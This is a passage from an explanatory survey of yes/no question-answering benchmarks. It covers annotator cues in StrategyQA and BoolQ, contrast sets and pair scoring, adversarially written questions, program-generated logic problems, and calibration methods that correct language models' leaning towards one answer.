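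The designers guarded against such habits mainly by having 23 people write the training questions and six others write the test questions. Earlier work by two of the designers had helped to show why this was needed. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) trained BERT on three datasets and found that it scored higher on all three when its input included the identity of each question's writer. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4%. BERT could also often identify the most productive writers from their questions alone.

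Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on questions by writers who were not in its training data. On OpenBookQA, its accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for each of five groups of new writers than on a random split of the same size. Results on the other two datasets were mixed. To check whether the new writers' questions were just harder, the researchers moved up to 30% of a productive writer's questions into the training set. Accuracy on that writer's questions rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, which suggests that familiarity with the writer mattered more than difficulty.

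Separating the writers removes the benefit of learning one person's habits. It doesn't help against habits that all the writers share, such as those that come from writing questions to fit an assigned answer. It also protects only the official test set, whose answers are not public. Researchers who train and score models themselves often split up the 2,290 public training questions, and because the released files don't identify who wrote each one, the same writers can end up on both sides of the split.

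The designers also checked for repeated wording. The most common three-word phrase appears 31 times in the training questions (1.4%) and five times in the test questions (1.0%). In HotpotQA, another multi-step benchmark, the figure is 9.2%. If a program could always answer correctly from a phrase that appears in 1% of questions, and guessed at random on the rest, it would score only half a percentage point above chance.

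Counting three-word phrases can't rule out other cues, however, such as the common single words that Niven and Kao found. StrategyQA's questions open with words like "Would", "Can" and "Did", and the count doesn't show how well these words predict the answer.

### The quality of the answer key

The designers, with access to the web, checked the answer key on 100 random questions. They agreed with 94 answers, disagreed with two, and found the other four questions ambiguous or impossible to settle. With only 100 questions, the 95% Wilson interval for the agreement rate is 87.5% to 97.2%.

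If this sample is typical, a model that always gave the true answer would score about 96%, because it would match the key on the 94 sound questions and about half of the four unclear ones. A score well above that would be suspicious, since a model could reach the key's wrong answers by reasoning only if it made a mistake.

In a separate check of 100 training questions, 95.5% needed several steps, but only 81% were also implicit. About a fifth of the benchmark therefore tests something slightly different from what the designers intended.

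The designers also answered 100 questions themselves to measure human performance, and got 87% right. They could search Wikipedia and look at each question's decomposition, but used the decomposition for only 14% of the questions. Ten of the 13 failures came from difficulty in finding evidence and three from ambiguous questions. The 87% is a rough guide to what careful people can do with a search engine, because the designers knew the benchmark well and the Wilson interval runs from 79% to 92%.

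### The first scores

Most of the models in the first experiments were versions of RoBERTa*, which had been trained on BoolQ, Twenty Questions (a set of 50,000 short common-sense questions) and DROP (which tests reasoning with numbers in a passage) before it was trained on StrategyQA. "Gold" paragraphs and decompositions are the ones the workers supplied.

| Model | Input | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
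| Always "no" | None | 53.9% |
| RoBERTa* | Question | 63.6% |
| RoBERTa | Question and retrieved text | 53.6% |
| RoBERTa* | Question and retrieved text | 63.6% |
| RoBERTa* | Question and text retrieved with a model's decomposition | 61.7% |
| RoBERTa* | Question and text retrieved with the gold decomposition | 62.0% |
| RoBERTa* | Question and gold paragraphs | 70.7% |
| RoBERTa* | Gold paragraphs and last gold step, with #1 and #2 left in place | 65.2% |
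| RoBERTa* | Last gold step, with answers from the gold paragraphs filled in | 72.0% |
| People | Question and Wikipedia search | 87% (of 100) |

The model scores are averages over seven runs. The paper's abstract gives about 66% for the best baseline, which matches none of them.

RoBERTa* scored 63.6% with or without retrieved text. But the search program found only 17.4% of the gold paragraphs in its top ten results, so the model usually had to answer without the evidence. Searching with the gold decomposition raised this to 28.2%, far below the 51% that people found without seeing a decomposition. Model-generated decompositions helped less, partly because they could be well formed but pointless. For a question about whether a lifeboat could rescue people in the Hooke Sea, one generated step was to find how deep a lifeboat can dive.

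Gold paragraphs raised the score by seven points, so evidence does help the model. But the paragraphs are sometimes incomplete. The designers checked those that a single worker had chosen for each of 100 questions and found enough evidence for only 79. Missing evidence may therefore explain part of the gap between the model's 70.7% and the human score.

The benefit of adding the decomposition is much less certain. For the 72.0% result, a separate model answered the earlier steps from the gold paragraphs, and RoBERTa* answered the last step with those answers filled in. In the Black Sea question, the last step would be to compare two depths. The score was 1.3 points higher than with paragraphs alone, a difference of about six of the 490 test questions, and scores varied by about a point between runs. The paper presents the result as proof that decompositions are useful. When RoBERTa* received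 the last step without the answers filled in, its score fell to 65.2%.

### What 63.6% from the question alone means

RoBERTa*, given no outside text, beat the majority baseline by 9.7 points, or about 48 more correct answers on the test set. The 95% margin of error on its score is about 4.3 points, so the gap is unlikely to be luck.

As with BoolQ questions asked without their passages, the score could come from recalled facts, cues or both. StrategyQA is an open-domain benchmark, meaning it supplies no text to answer from, so recalling facts is legitimate. For example, the answer key gives "no" for "Can a honey bee sting a human more than once?" A model that has learned that a bee loses its stinger and dies can answer this properly from the question alone. People also rely on recall to some extent, as the designers needed only 1.25 searches per question on average.

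Plain RoBERTa's 53.6% is some evidence against strong cues in the questions' wording that give away the answers. The model trained on the same 2,290 questions as RoBERTa*, so it could have learned such cues, but it did no better than always answering no. This evidence is fairly weak because the training set was small and the model's input also contained retrieved text, which could have obscured patterns in the questions. A question-only score for plain RoBERTa would have been a better test, but the paper doesn't report one.

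RoBERTa* differs from plain RoBERTa only in its training on the three extra datasets, so that training must account for the ten-point gap between them when both use retrieved text. RoBERTa* may have learned from Twenty Questions to apply stored knowledge to short yes/no questions. It may also have learned how people tend to word questions whose answer is no. We can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

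Some fairly simple controls could test how well a model can guess from a question's wording alone. One is to mask the content words, then train and test a model on the masked questions. The honey bee question would become "Can a ___ ___ a ___ more than once?" The model couldn't use knowledge of the subject, so any accuracy above the majority baseline would come from the wording. A stricter version would keep only the opening word or two, such as "Would" or "Can a".

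Another control is to swap the entities and check whether the model's answer changes when it should. A wasp can sting more than once, so replacing "honey bee" with "wasp" changes the correct answer to yes. A model that relies on knowledge of insects should change its answer, while one that relies on the phrase "more than once" should not. A test can also change the cue while keeping the correct answer the same, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* does with its records of models' mistakes. For StrategyQA, this would mean rewording the question without changing its meaning.

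*Back to Square One* (2021) used controls of this kind on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader must work out which of two nouns a pronoun refers to. One control removed both nouns, and the other kept only the part of the sentence with the pronoun. Neither version should contain enough information to answer.

No published study appears to have run the masking, opening-word or entity-swap controls on StrategyQA, although several have altered its questions for other purposes. *CASE* (2026) masks part of each question while a Llama model answers, but leaves the model's written reasoning visible. Accuracy improved with moderate masking, presumably because the model could read its conclusion from the reasoning. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) replaced key terms in StrategyQA questions and swapped words such as "all" and "some". They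 measured how well people and other models could predict a model's answers to the new questions, not whether those answers were right.

*DUPEd StrategyQA* keeps the questions but changes the supporting facts. In one example, the facts include the claim that dandelions are vertebrates, and the question is whether a dandelion could suffer from hepatitis. The dataset can test whether a model follows the text it is given. If a model ignores the text, the dataset can't show whether it relied on knowledge of botany or on cues in the question's wording, because both would lead to the same answer.

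*Better Retrieval May Not Lead to Better Question Answering* (Liang, Khot and colleagues, 2022) tested how much evidence helps on StrategyQA. The question-answering model UnifiedQA was trained on questions with four paragraphs each, with some of the gold paragraphs replaced by distractors, which were other paragraphs retrieved by search. Including all of the gold paragraphs instead of 20% of them raised accuracy only from 63% to 66%, which was within the variation between runs. The same change raised accuracy from 70.9% to 79.8% on yes/no questions from HotpotQA, where the wording makes the steps more explicit, so the yes/no format alone can't explain why evidence helped so little on StrategyQA.

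Liang and colleagues then took questions whose context contained all the gold paragraphs and removed parts of the input. The StrategyQA model did almost as well with only the distractors as with only the gold paragraphs, and much better than with the question alone. The question-only score may be low partly because the model had always seen paragraphs in training. Some distractors may also have contained useful facts, since they came from a search for relevant material and were not chosen at random.

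The gold paragraphs often leave much of the reasoning to the model. One StrategyQA question is whether the average number of peas in a pod would be enough commas for a billion. The gold paragraph on peas includes only the fact that a pod contains several, and the one on billions has the number written out but no count of its commas. A model could fail to benefit from such evidence because it couldn't do the remaining reasoning, even if the question's wording contained no cues. Liang and colleagues leave open why the model relied on the distractors.

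## Paired, adversarial and generated question sets, 2020–2022

Between 2020 and 2022, benchmark designers tried three new ways to stop models from using cues to guess answers. Some altered existing questions so that nearly the same wording could have either answer, some rewarded people for writing questions that a model got wrong, and some generated logic problems with a program.

### Altered BoolQ questions

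A contrast set is a group of questions that differ only slightly, usually so that the correct answer changes. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made such sets for ten benchmarks, including BoolQ, in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. One BoolQ question is "Does the president live in the White House?", and its passage mentions that every US president since John Adams has lived there. The altered question is "Did George Washington live in the White House?" The answer changes from yes to no because Washington came before Adams. A model that answers yes because the question and the passage share a topic gets the altered question wrong.

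The edits are small so that any cue in the unchanged words appears with both answers. Gardner and colleagues recommend that experts on the benchmark write the edits without a model's help, because people who see a model's answers tend to target its quirks. For BoolQ, one person wrote 339 altered questions based on 70 originals and another checked them, which took about 16 hours in all. RoBERTa scored 86.1% on the original test and 71.1% on the altered questions. It got every question right in 59.0% of the 70 sets, a measure the researchers call consistency. With so few sets, that figure has a margin of error of about 12 points.

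Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, altered BoolQ questions on a larger scale. Online workers saw a question with its passage and answer, and added or removed up to four terms to flip the answer. The researchers asked them to keep editing until a RoBERTa model had low confidence in the correct answer, though the model didn't have to answer wrongly. Other workers then answered the new questions, and the researchers dropped any that these workers disagreed on. This produced 17,323 questions in 4,064 clusters of closely related questions.

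| Question set | Majority baseline | RoBERTa trained on BoolQ | RoBERTa trained on BoolQ and the clusters | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BoolQ | 62.2% | 86.1% | 85.5% | 89.0% |
| Experts' altered questions | 50.7% | 71.1% | 76.4% | Not tested |
| Workers' clusters | 53.2% | 68.7% | 81.1% | 89.4% |

People did equally well on the original questions and the workers' clusters, so RoBERTa's lower score doesn't mean the altered questions are harder to understand.

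Some of the drop could come from a bias toward yes, which is the correct answer to 62% of the original questions but only about half of the experts' questions. Suppose RoBERTa answered some questions reliably and said yes to all the others. To score 86.1% on the original test, it would have to answer 63% of the questions reliably, and it would then score about 82% on the experts' questions. Even this extreme bias would explain only about four of the 15 points. Most of the drop must have another cause, such as reliance on cues or weaker comprehension of the passages than the original score suggested.

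Adding the clusters to the training data raised RoBERTa's score on them by 12 points, but some of this gain may come from learning how the workers edit. The five-point gain on the experts' questions is better evidence of improvement because different people wrote those. When trained on the clusters alone, RoBERTa scored 69.3% on the experts' questions, slightly worse than when trained on BoolQ alone.

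### Scoring pairs with opposite answers

As with the paired images, a test can be scored so that a model gets a point only when it answers both questions in a pair correctly. If the correct answers are opposite, random guessing gets 25% of the points and always giving the same answer gets none. A model that answers yes with probability *g*, regardless of the question, gets *g*(1 − *g*) of the pairs right, or 16% if it answers yes 80% of the time. All of these models would have 50% accuracy if each question were scored separately. Researchers later applied the same scoring to reversed comparisons, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?"

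Pair scoring penalizes a model for favoring one answer, whereas balanced accuracy only removes the reward for doing so. The earlier model, which knows 30% of the answers, has a balanced accuracy of 65% whether it flips a coin on the rest or always guesses yes. If it flips a coin, it gets 0.65 × 0.65, or 42%, of the pairs right, assuming its successes on the two questions are independent. If it always guesses yes, it gets only 30% right.

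Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, calculate the range of pair scores possible at a given accuracy. Suppose a model answers 130 of 200 questions correctly, and the questions form 100 pairs. If each of the 70 wrong answers falls in a different pair, 30 pairs are fully right. If the wrong answers fall two to a pair, they affect only 35 pairs, and 65 are fully right. The pair score at 65% accuracy must therefore be between 30% and 65%. For any accuracy *a* above one half, the lower limit is 2*a* − 1, which is also the score given by the old correction for guessing. When the two questions in each pair have opposite correct answers, the pair score also can't exceed the competence floor, because each fully right pair needs one correct yes and one correct no.

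To find what chance would give, Johnson and Marasović count the ways of distributing *a* right answers (now a number, not a share) over *n* pairs. The probability that exactly *c* pairs are fully right is

P(*c*) = (*n* choose *c*) × (*n* − *c* choose *a* − 2*c*) × 2^(*a* − 2*c*) / (2*n* choose *a*)

The first term counts the ways to pick the fully right pairs, the second counts the ways to pick the half-right pairs, and the power of two counts the ways to pick which answer is right in each half-right pair. With five pairs and eight right answers, there are 45 patterns. Forty have three fully right pairs and five have four, so chance gives three fully right pairs 89% of the time.

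Johnson and Marasović propose a measure called relative consistency, which is the probability that a random pattern of answers with the same accuracy as the model has no more fully right pairs than the model did. In one of their examples, a model with 130 right answers and 45 fully right pairs out of 100 has a relative consistency of 93%. A model with 150 right answers and 55 fully right pairs scores higher on both counts, but its relative consistency is only 37%, because a random pattern with its accuracy would have about 56 fully right pairs. Real questions vary in difficulty, but the calculation treats them all as equally difficult.

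A low pair score can reveal that a model is giving a fixed answer, as it did on one of the ten benchmarks that Gardner and colleagues altered. The task was to decide whether a phrase belongs to a verb, as in "We ate spaghetti with forks", or to a noun, as in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". The model averaged 55.3% on the original and altered sentences. If its answers to the two sentences were independent, it would have got about 31% of pairs fully right, but it got 17.3%. Gardner and colleagues explain that the model nearly always gave the same answer for a given combination of verb, noun and preposition, even when the rest of the phrase changed.

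Larger sets are harder to get fully right, so scores from sets of different sizes are not comparable. BoolQ's sets average almost six questions, including the original. If RoBERTa's errors had been independent, it would have got about 17% of sets of that size fully right. It actually got 59.0% fully right, so its errors were concentrated in some of the sets, although uneven set sizes may explain part of the difference.

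For clusters of varying size, Khashabi and colleagues take every group of *k* questions within a cluster and calculate the share of groups in which the model answers all the questions correctly. A model that answers three of a cluster's four questions correctly scores 75% on single questions, 50% on pairs (three of the six), 25% on groups of three and zero on all four. RoBERTa scored 17 points below people on groups of four.

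### A test for single-word cues

Researchers can also check the words directly, to see whether editing has removed the cues. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a statistical test for this. They argue that no single word should predict the answer in a test of language understanding, because a word's effect depends on the words around it. Take the *n* questions that contain a certain word, and let *p̂* be the share of them that have a certain answer. If the word isn't a cue, *p̂* should be close to *p*₀, which is ½ when yes and no are equally common. The test measures the gap in standard errors:

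*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

In the earlier example of an annotation artifact, 18 of the 20 questions containing "ever" had the answer no. This gives *z* = (0.9 − 0.5)/√(0.25/20), or about 3.6. Twenty coin flips would produce at least 18 heads only about once in 5,000 tries. But a benchmark with 1,000 different words would have 1,000 opportunities for a coincidence like this. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide the acceptable error rate by the number of words, a method called the Bonferroni correction. To keep the overall error rate at 1%, a word would need a *z* of about 4.3, which "ever" does not reach.

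The share needed to pass is ½ + *z*/(2√*n*), so it falls as a word becomes more common. At the same threshold, a word in 100 questions needs the same answer in 71% of them, while a word in 1,000 questions needs only 57%. A word can pass the test and still be of little use for guessing. If a word with a 57% share appeared in a tenth of a benchmark's questions, following it would add only 0.7 points to the score expected from random guessing.

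Collecting more questions from the same writers makes a cue easier to detect but doesn't remove it. Suppose "ever" questions start out evenly split between yes and no answers, and writers discard a fraction *r* of those whose answer is yes. The answer is then no for 1/(2 − *r*) of the remaining "ever" questions, or 67% if writers discard half, however many questions they write.

Many words in the original BoolQ questions leaned detectably towards yes, and almost none did in the experts' altered questions. This contrast is somewhat weaker than it looks, because the test compared each word's share of yes answers with ½, although 62% of BoolQ's answers are yes. A neutral word that appeared in 300 questions would therefore have a *z* of about 4.3. Setting *p*₀, the expected share, to the base rate would separate cues from the general imbalance. The altered set is also so small that the test could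 miss weak cues.

Gardner and colleagues also show that edits should flip the answer about half the time if researchers plan to use the edited questions on their own. If every edit kept "ever" but flipped the answer, the word would go with yes instead of no in 90% of the edited questions, which would reverse the cue without removing it. For the median word in the BoolQ edits, 43% of edits changed the answer. On a benchmark of film reviews, every edit changed the answer, and the cues looked no weaker afterwards. Pair scoring avoids this problem because it requires a correct answer to both versions.

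### A game against a model

In *CommonsenseQA 2.0*, Talmor, Yoran and colleagues (2022) turned question writing into a game. The program gave each player a topic, such as "playing card", and a phrase, such as "is capable of". One player wrote "A playing card is capable of cutting soft cheese", which counts as a yes/no question because it is judged true or false. RoBERTa answered, and the player marked the answer right or wrong.

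Players earned five points for beating the model, plus up to eight more for using the topic and the phrase. If the model was right, they earned three points. They lost points if other players rejected the question or disagreed with their answer. The researchers retrained the model five times on the questions collected so far, so that players couldn't keep exploiting the same weakness. They also removed 421 questions that closely matched text in Google search results, since players could win by looking up obscure facts such as "Lobsters taste with their feet".

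Players wrote 144,682 questions, of which the researchers kept 14,343. The answer is no for 50.7% of these, so giving the same answer every time scores about 50%. The set includes questions that RoBERTa got right. In an average session, a player wrote 32 questions and beat the model on 12.

As a further check, the researchers wrote 276 variations on 60 of the questions. For example, they changed "A bird has 3 wings" to "A bird has wings" and "A bird has only one wing".

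| | Test accuracy | Accuracy on the 60 contrast sets | Contrast sets fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, shown five examples | 52.9% | 53.6% | 3.3% |
| T5, trained on the benchmark | 67.8% | 68.8% | 11.7% |
| UNICORN, trained on the benchmark | 70.2% | 68.8% | 18.3% |
| People, by majority vote | 94.1% (development questions) | Not tested | Not tested |

T5 is a Google language model, and UNICORN is a version of it with extra training on common-sense questions. Both had 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion but no training on this benchmark, and it was barely more accurate than always giving the same answer. It got two of the 60 contrast sets fully right, where random guessing would average about one. T5 got seven, the number expected if its errors were independent at 68.8% accuracy, so getting one version of a question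 right did little to predict whether it would get the others right.

The human score of 94.1% is for the majority vote of several people, and individuals averaged 90.3%. The answer key is also based on people's votes, combined by a statistical model. The researchers compared that model's labels with their own and found 92% correct, although they later filtered the questions further. A system with perfect common sense might therefore score in the low or middle nineties.

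When Talmor and colleagues added Google search results to the input, UNICORN's score rose from 70.2% to about 73%, so most of its errors remained. Search results can also mislead. GPT-3 answered that "all the leaves are brown" is true, apparently because it treated a song lyric as a statement of fact.

### Are adversarial questions fair?

Choosing questions that one model gets wrong can make that model look worse than equally good ones. Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes/no questions correctly and make unrelated errors. On a test containing only the first model's errors, the first model scores zero and the second scores 80%. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that this rewards researchers for building models that differ from the chosen one, even if they are no better, and that it can remove whole skills from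 a test if the chosen model has already mastered them. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) warns that adversarial questions may give rare events too much weight.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four benchmarks with each of 18 models in turn. The filter trained many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the questions and removed the questions that most of the classifiers got right. On MultiNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, no model scored above 45% (chance is about 33%).

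The models' ranking changed with the filter. A model usually fell several places when the filter used its own base model, and its rank never improved. The filters also kept a disproportionate number of questions whose answers people disagreed on. Phang and colleagues note that some instability is expected, because small differences reorder models that all score close to chance. These small differences can't explain why models did particularly badly on questions filtered with their own base model.

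People who write questions against a model seem to create a similar bias. In the *Adversarial NLI* benchmark (2019), annotators tried to fool a model with sentence pairs that another person would label correctly. Phang and colleagues found that most models scored at chance on its second and third rounds, but RoBERTa, which the annotators had targeted in those rounds, scored well below chance. They had too few such datasets to measure how large the effect usually is.

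Researchers who build adversarial benchmarks have several replies. *Adversarial NLI* is meant to challenge future models, not only the one its writers faced. *Dynabench* (2021), a paper on a platform for collecting such questions, acknowledges the risk of unnatural data and recommends using several different models as opponents. It also recommends testing new models on earlier rounds and ordinary benchmarks to detect any loss of old skills. Phang and colleagues agree that using several opponents could spread the disadvantage more fairly, but this wouldn't remove the excess of disputed questions.

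CommonsenseQA 2.0 provides some evidence that questions written to fool one model are also harder for another. Players competed only against RoBERTa, but as it was retrained, UNICORN's accuracy on newly written questions fell from about 74% to 66%. It rose again to almost 70% after the game started notifying players about rejected questions, apparently because they became more cautious. UNICORN's score therefore depended on the players' opponent and the rules of the game.

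In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) concludes that absolute scores on adversarially collected tests are meaningless as measures of ability, because if a model makes any errors, someone can build a test on which it scores zero. This holds for tests made entirely of a model's errors, but less strongly for CommonsenseQA 2.0 and StrategyQA, which include questions that some of the opposing models got right. UNICORN's 70.2% is still not an estimate of how often it would be right about everyday common sense. Contrast sets written without a model don't favor one model over another, but they too differ from the questions people normally ask.

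### A distractor for "Sally is a cat"

Problems generated by a program avoid the habits of human writers and don't depend on the choice of an opposing model, but the program can leave its own cues. *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems whose facts and questions come from a program. For each question, the program randomly selects a true conclusion or its negation, so the correct answers are balanced between "true" and "false".

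Suppose a problem states that every cat is a mammal, every mammal is a vertebrate, and Sally is a cat, then asks whether it is true or false that Sally is a vertebrate. A model should infer that Sally is a mammal and therefore a vertebrate. But the program originally mentioned the property in the question only once among the general facts, so a model could answer "true" because the sentence "Every … is a vertebrate" didn't contain "not", without checking whether the sentence applied to Sally. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, predicted "true" or "false" almost perfectly on problems of this kind.

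Saparov and He therefore added a distractor such as "Every insect is not a vertebrate" at a random position. The facts now include both "is a vertebrate" and "is not a vertebrate", so a model has to work out which applies to Sally. Picking one at random would be right half the time.

The distractor leaves another possible shortcut. Its subject, "insect", is a new category with no links to the others, so it appears in only one sentence, while "mammal" also appears in the sentence about cats. A program could answer correctly by ignoring the category mentioned only once, without following the steps from Sally to vertebrate. Linking insects to a few other categories would block this shortcut.

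InstructGPT apparently didn't use that shortcut reliably. On five-step problems with invented categories such as "wumpus", its accuracy fell to chance when the facts came in the reverse order of the proof steps. With real categories and true facts, it did about as well on five-step problems as on three-step ones. Saparov and He found that it used its existing knowledge to skip steps, so they used invented words for their main tests.

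Saparov and He also checked the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Because the problems use simple sentences, a program could translate each step into logic and test whether it followed from the facts. Across 48 experiments, the share of correct answers closely matched the share of valid proofs when the checker allowed skipped steps and some extra rules of deduction. They conclude that the final answer is a good measure of reasoning on these problems. That conclusion depends on the distractor, because without it InstructGPT could get nearly perfect answers by matching a single sentence.

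### Old scores and current models

The models in these experiments date from 2022 or earlier, so the gaps between their scores and people's are not evidence about the models of late 2026. Bowman gives an example of how quickly such results go out of date. In 2017, researchers showed that adding misleading text to the passages in SQuAD, a reading test, could fool the best systems. The strongest scored 39 out of 100 on one altered version. BERT scored 64 a year later, and XLNet scored 69 in 2019, but papers continued to cite the 2017 result as a weakness of current systems.

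The scoring arithmetic is the same for every model, so it hasn't become outdated in the same way. A current model's high score on the published BoolQ or CommonsenseQA 2.0 questions would be harder to interpret, because the model may have seen the questions in training. PrOntoQA's code is public, so researchers can generate problems that no model has seen, with new invented words and better-hidden distractors.

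## Language models' own leaning towards one answer, and the prime-number test, 2021–2023

The models in the early experiments could learn a benchmark's cues because researchers trained them on its questions. GPT-3 and its successors usually get no such training. Researchers instead give them the task in a prompt, often with a few solved examples. A prompted model has little chance to learn that questions containing "ever" tend to have the answer no in a particular benchmark, but it can still lean towards yes or no because of the prompt or the text it was trained on. Most of ChatGPT's errors on StrategyQA were answers of no when the correct answer was yes, which suggests a leaning of this kind.

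A language model gives a probability to every possible next word. To get a yes/no answer, researchers can compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and take the more probable word. A model that leans towards one answer gives that word extra probability, whatever the question.

### Three causes of a leaning

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, asked GPT-3 to label film reviews as positive or negative after showing it a few labeled reviews. Accuracy depended heavily on details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the examples. With one pair of examples, a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 88.5%, but it scored 51.3% when the researchers swapped the two.

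They traced this instability to three biases. Majority-label bias is a tendency to repeat the most common answer among the examples in the prompt. Adding a single example sometimes lowered accuracy because the model often just repeated that example's label. Recency bias is a tendency to repeat the answers nearest the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh majority-label bias. In one prompt, three of the four examples were positive but the last was negative, and the model called nearly 90% of the test reviews negative.

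Common-token bias is a model's tendency to favor words that were frequent in its pretraining text. On a task with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". On yes/no questions, this bias would favor "yes" or "no", whichever is more frequent in similar contexts.

The combined effect was usually a simple shift in the probabilities. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave most reviews a high probability of being positive, including many negative ones. But positive reviews generally got higher probabilities than negative ones, so raising the threshold for calling a review positive from the usual 0.5 to 0.68 would have made the model 94% accurate.

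### Contextual calibration

Finding the best threshold normally requires questions with known answers. Zhao and colleagues estimate it without them by replacing the test question with a content-free input such as "N/A". A model with no leaning should give each answer the same probability for such an input. After two example reviews, one negative and one positive, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive.

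The correction, called contextual calibration, divides each answer's probability by the probability that the answer received for the content-free input. In the paper's notation, **p** is the list of answer probabilities for a real question and **p**_cf is the list for the content-free input:

**q** = softmax(**Wp** + **b**), with **W** = diag(**p**_cf)⁻¹ and **b** = 0

The matrix **W** does the dividing, and softmax turns the results back into probabilities without changing their order. (In statistics, "calibration" more often means matching a model's stated confidence to how often it is right, which is a different aim.)

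Suppose a model answers "N/A" with 0.70 for yes and 0.30 for no, and then gets four real questions:

| Correct answer | Probability of yes | Yes ÷ 0.70 | No ÷ 0.30 | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.90 | 1.29 | 0.33 | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | 0.75 | 1.07 | 0.83 | Yes | Yes |
| No | 0.60 | 0.86 | 1.33 | Yes | No |
| No | 0.55 | 0.79 | 1.50 | Yes | No |

The model answers yes to all four questions before calibration, scoring 50%, and gets all four right afterwards. With two options, the division has the same effect as raising the threshold for yes from 0.5 to the content-free probability of yes, here 0.70.

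Zhao and colleagues report average accuracies over five random sets of examples. With four examples in the prompt, the results on their two tasks with two possible answers were:

| Task | GPT-3 parameters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2.7 billion | 59.1% | 79.9% |
| Film reviews | 175 billion | 93.6% | 94.3% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 2.7 billion | 44.0% | 54.5% |
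| Does one sentence follow from another? | 175 billion | 58.7% | 60.4% |

The small model gained 21 points on film reviews, so its leaning had hidden a good deal of ability. On the sentence task it ended up only slightly above chance, which suggests that it had little ability at that task.

The choice of content-free input also affects accuracy. In one film-review test, accuracy rose from 66.5% without calibration to 74.2% with "N/A", 69.1% with "the" and 79.3% with a string of random letters. The researchers averaged the results for "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty input, which gave 79.0%.

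### Several wordings for one answer

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes another way the most probable answer can be wrong. One question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options include "Whirlpool bath" and "Puddle". A model may give most of its probability to "Bathtub", which is a good answer but not one of the options. That leaves little for "Whirlpool bath", so "Puddle" may score higher. Different wordings of the same idea compete for a fixed total of probability, which the researchers call surface form competition.

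Their remedy is to score each option by how much the question raises its probability:

score(*y*) = P(*y* | question) / P(*y* | domain premise)

The domain premise is a short text that fits the task but leaves out the question, such as "the answer is:". "Whirlpool bath" is improbable after that text, so even a modest probability after the real question gives it a high score. For yes/no questions, the formula is the same as in contextual calibration, but with a different blank input.

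Yes/no answers have fewer alternative wordings, but a model can still split its probability among "Yes", "yes" and "Correct". According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), this split cannot change which answer wins if the total probability of all other wordings is smaller than the gap between the two options. For example, if "Yes" has 0.55, "No" has 0.35 and all other wordings share 0.10, then "No" would reach only 0.45 even if the entire remainder were counted towards it.

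Holtzman and colleagues' method beat the alternatives on most of their datasets, but not on BoolQ. They also tried a score that ignores the question and the passage, and therefore gives the same answer every time:

| GPT-3 parameters | Question ignored | Plain probability | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 62.2% | 58.5% | 53.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 37.8% | 61.0% | 61.0% |
| 13 billion | 62.2% | 61.1% | 60.3% |
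| 175 billion | 37.8% | 62.5% | 64.0% |

Since 62.2% of the answers are yes, the first column shows that two of the models always said yes when they saw no question and the other two always said no. Models in the same family can evidently favour opposite answers. Only the largest model beat the majority baseline, and not by much. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that the questions needed more reasoning than these models could do.

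The correction lowered the smallest model's accuracy by five points. That model leaned towards yes, the more common answer on BoolQ, so its leaning had probably raised its accuracy. A correction that works as intended can therefore lower accuracy on a test where one answer is more common. Balanced accuracy, which gives yes and no questions equal weight, would show whether the model had become worse at telling them apart.

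### Better estimates of the answer prior

Calibration depends on a good estimate of the answer prior, and "N/A" often gives a poor one. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found that the subject of a test can itself bias a model towards one answer. They gave the model GPT-J random English words and asked whether the text was hateful or neutral, and it had no preference. When the random words came from a collection of tweets used to test hate-speech detection, the vocabulary alone led it to give "hate" a probability of 0.95, although the words were in no meaningful order.

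Fei and colleagues therefore estimate the prior from random words drawn from the test questions, averaged over 20 samples. On three sets of tweets, this raised GPT-J's average score from 50.8 to 64.2, while contextual calibration lowered it to 48.4. (The score is macro-F1, which gives each class equal weight.)

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, describe another problem with blank inputs. If the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, and "N/A" replaces both, the two texts match. The model may then reasonably favor "yes", and calibration would wrongly correct for this as a general leaning. Random words used as inputs can also happen to be related. Zhou and colleagues instead average the model's outputs over a batch of real test questions and subtract each answer's average from its score.

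Batch calibration doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it works best when yes and no are about equally common among them. Suppose 80% of a batch's correct answers are yes, and an unbiased model gives each correct answer a probability of 0.8. Its average probability for yes is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. Batch calibration would count the excess over one half as bias, and could change a correct but low-confidence yes to a no. The method also needs a batch of test questions, so *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) uses it to locate bias and doesn't recommend it for deployed systems.

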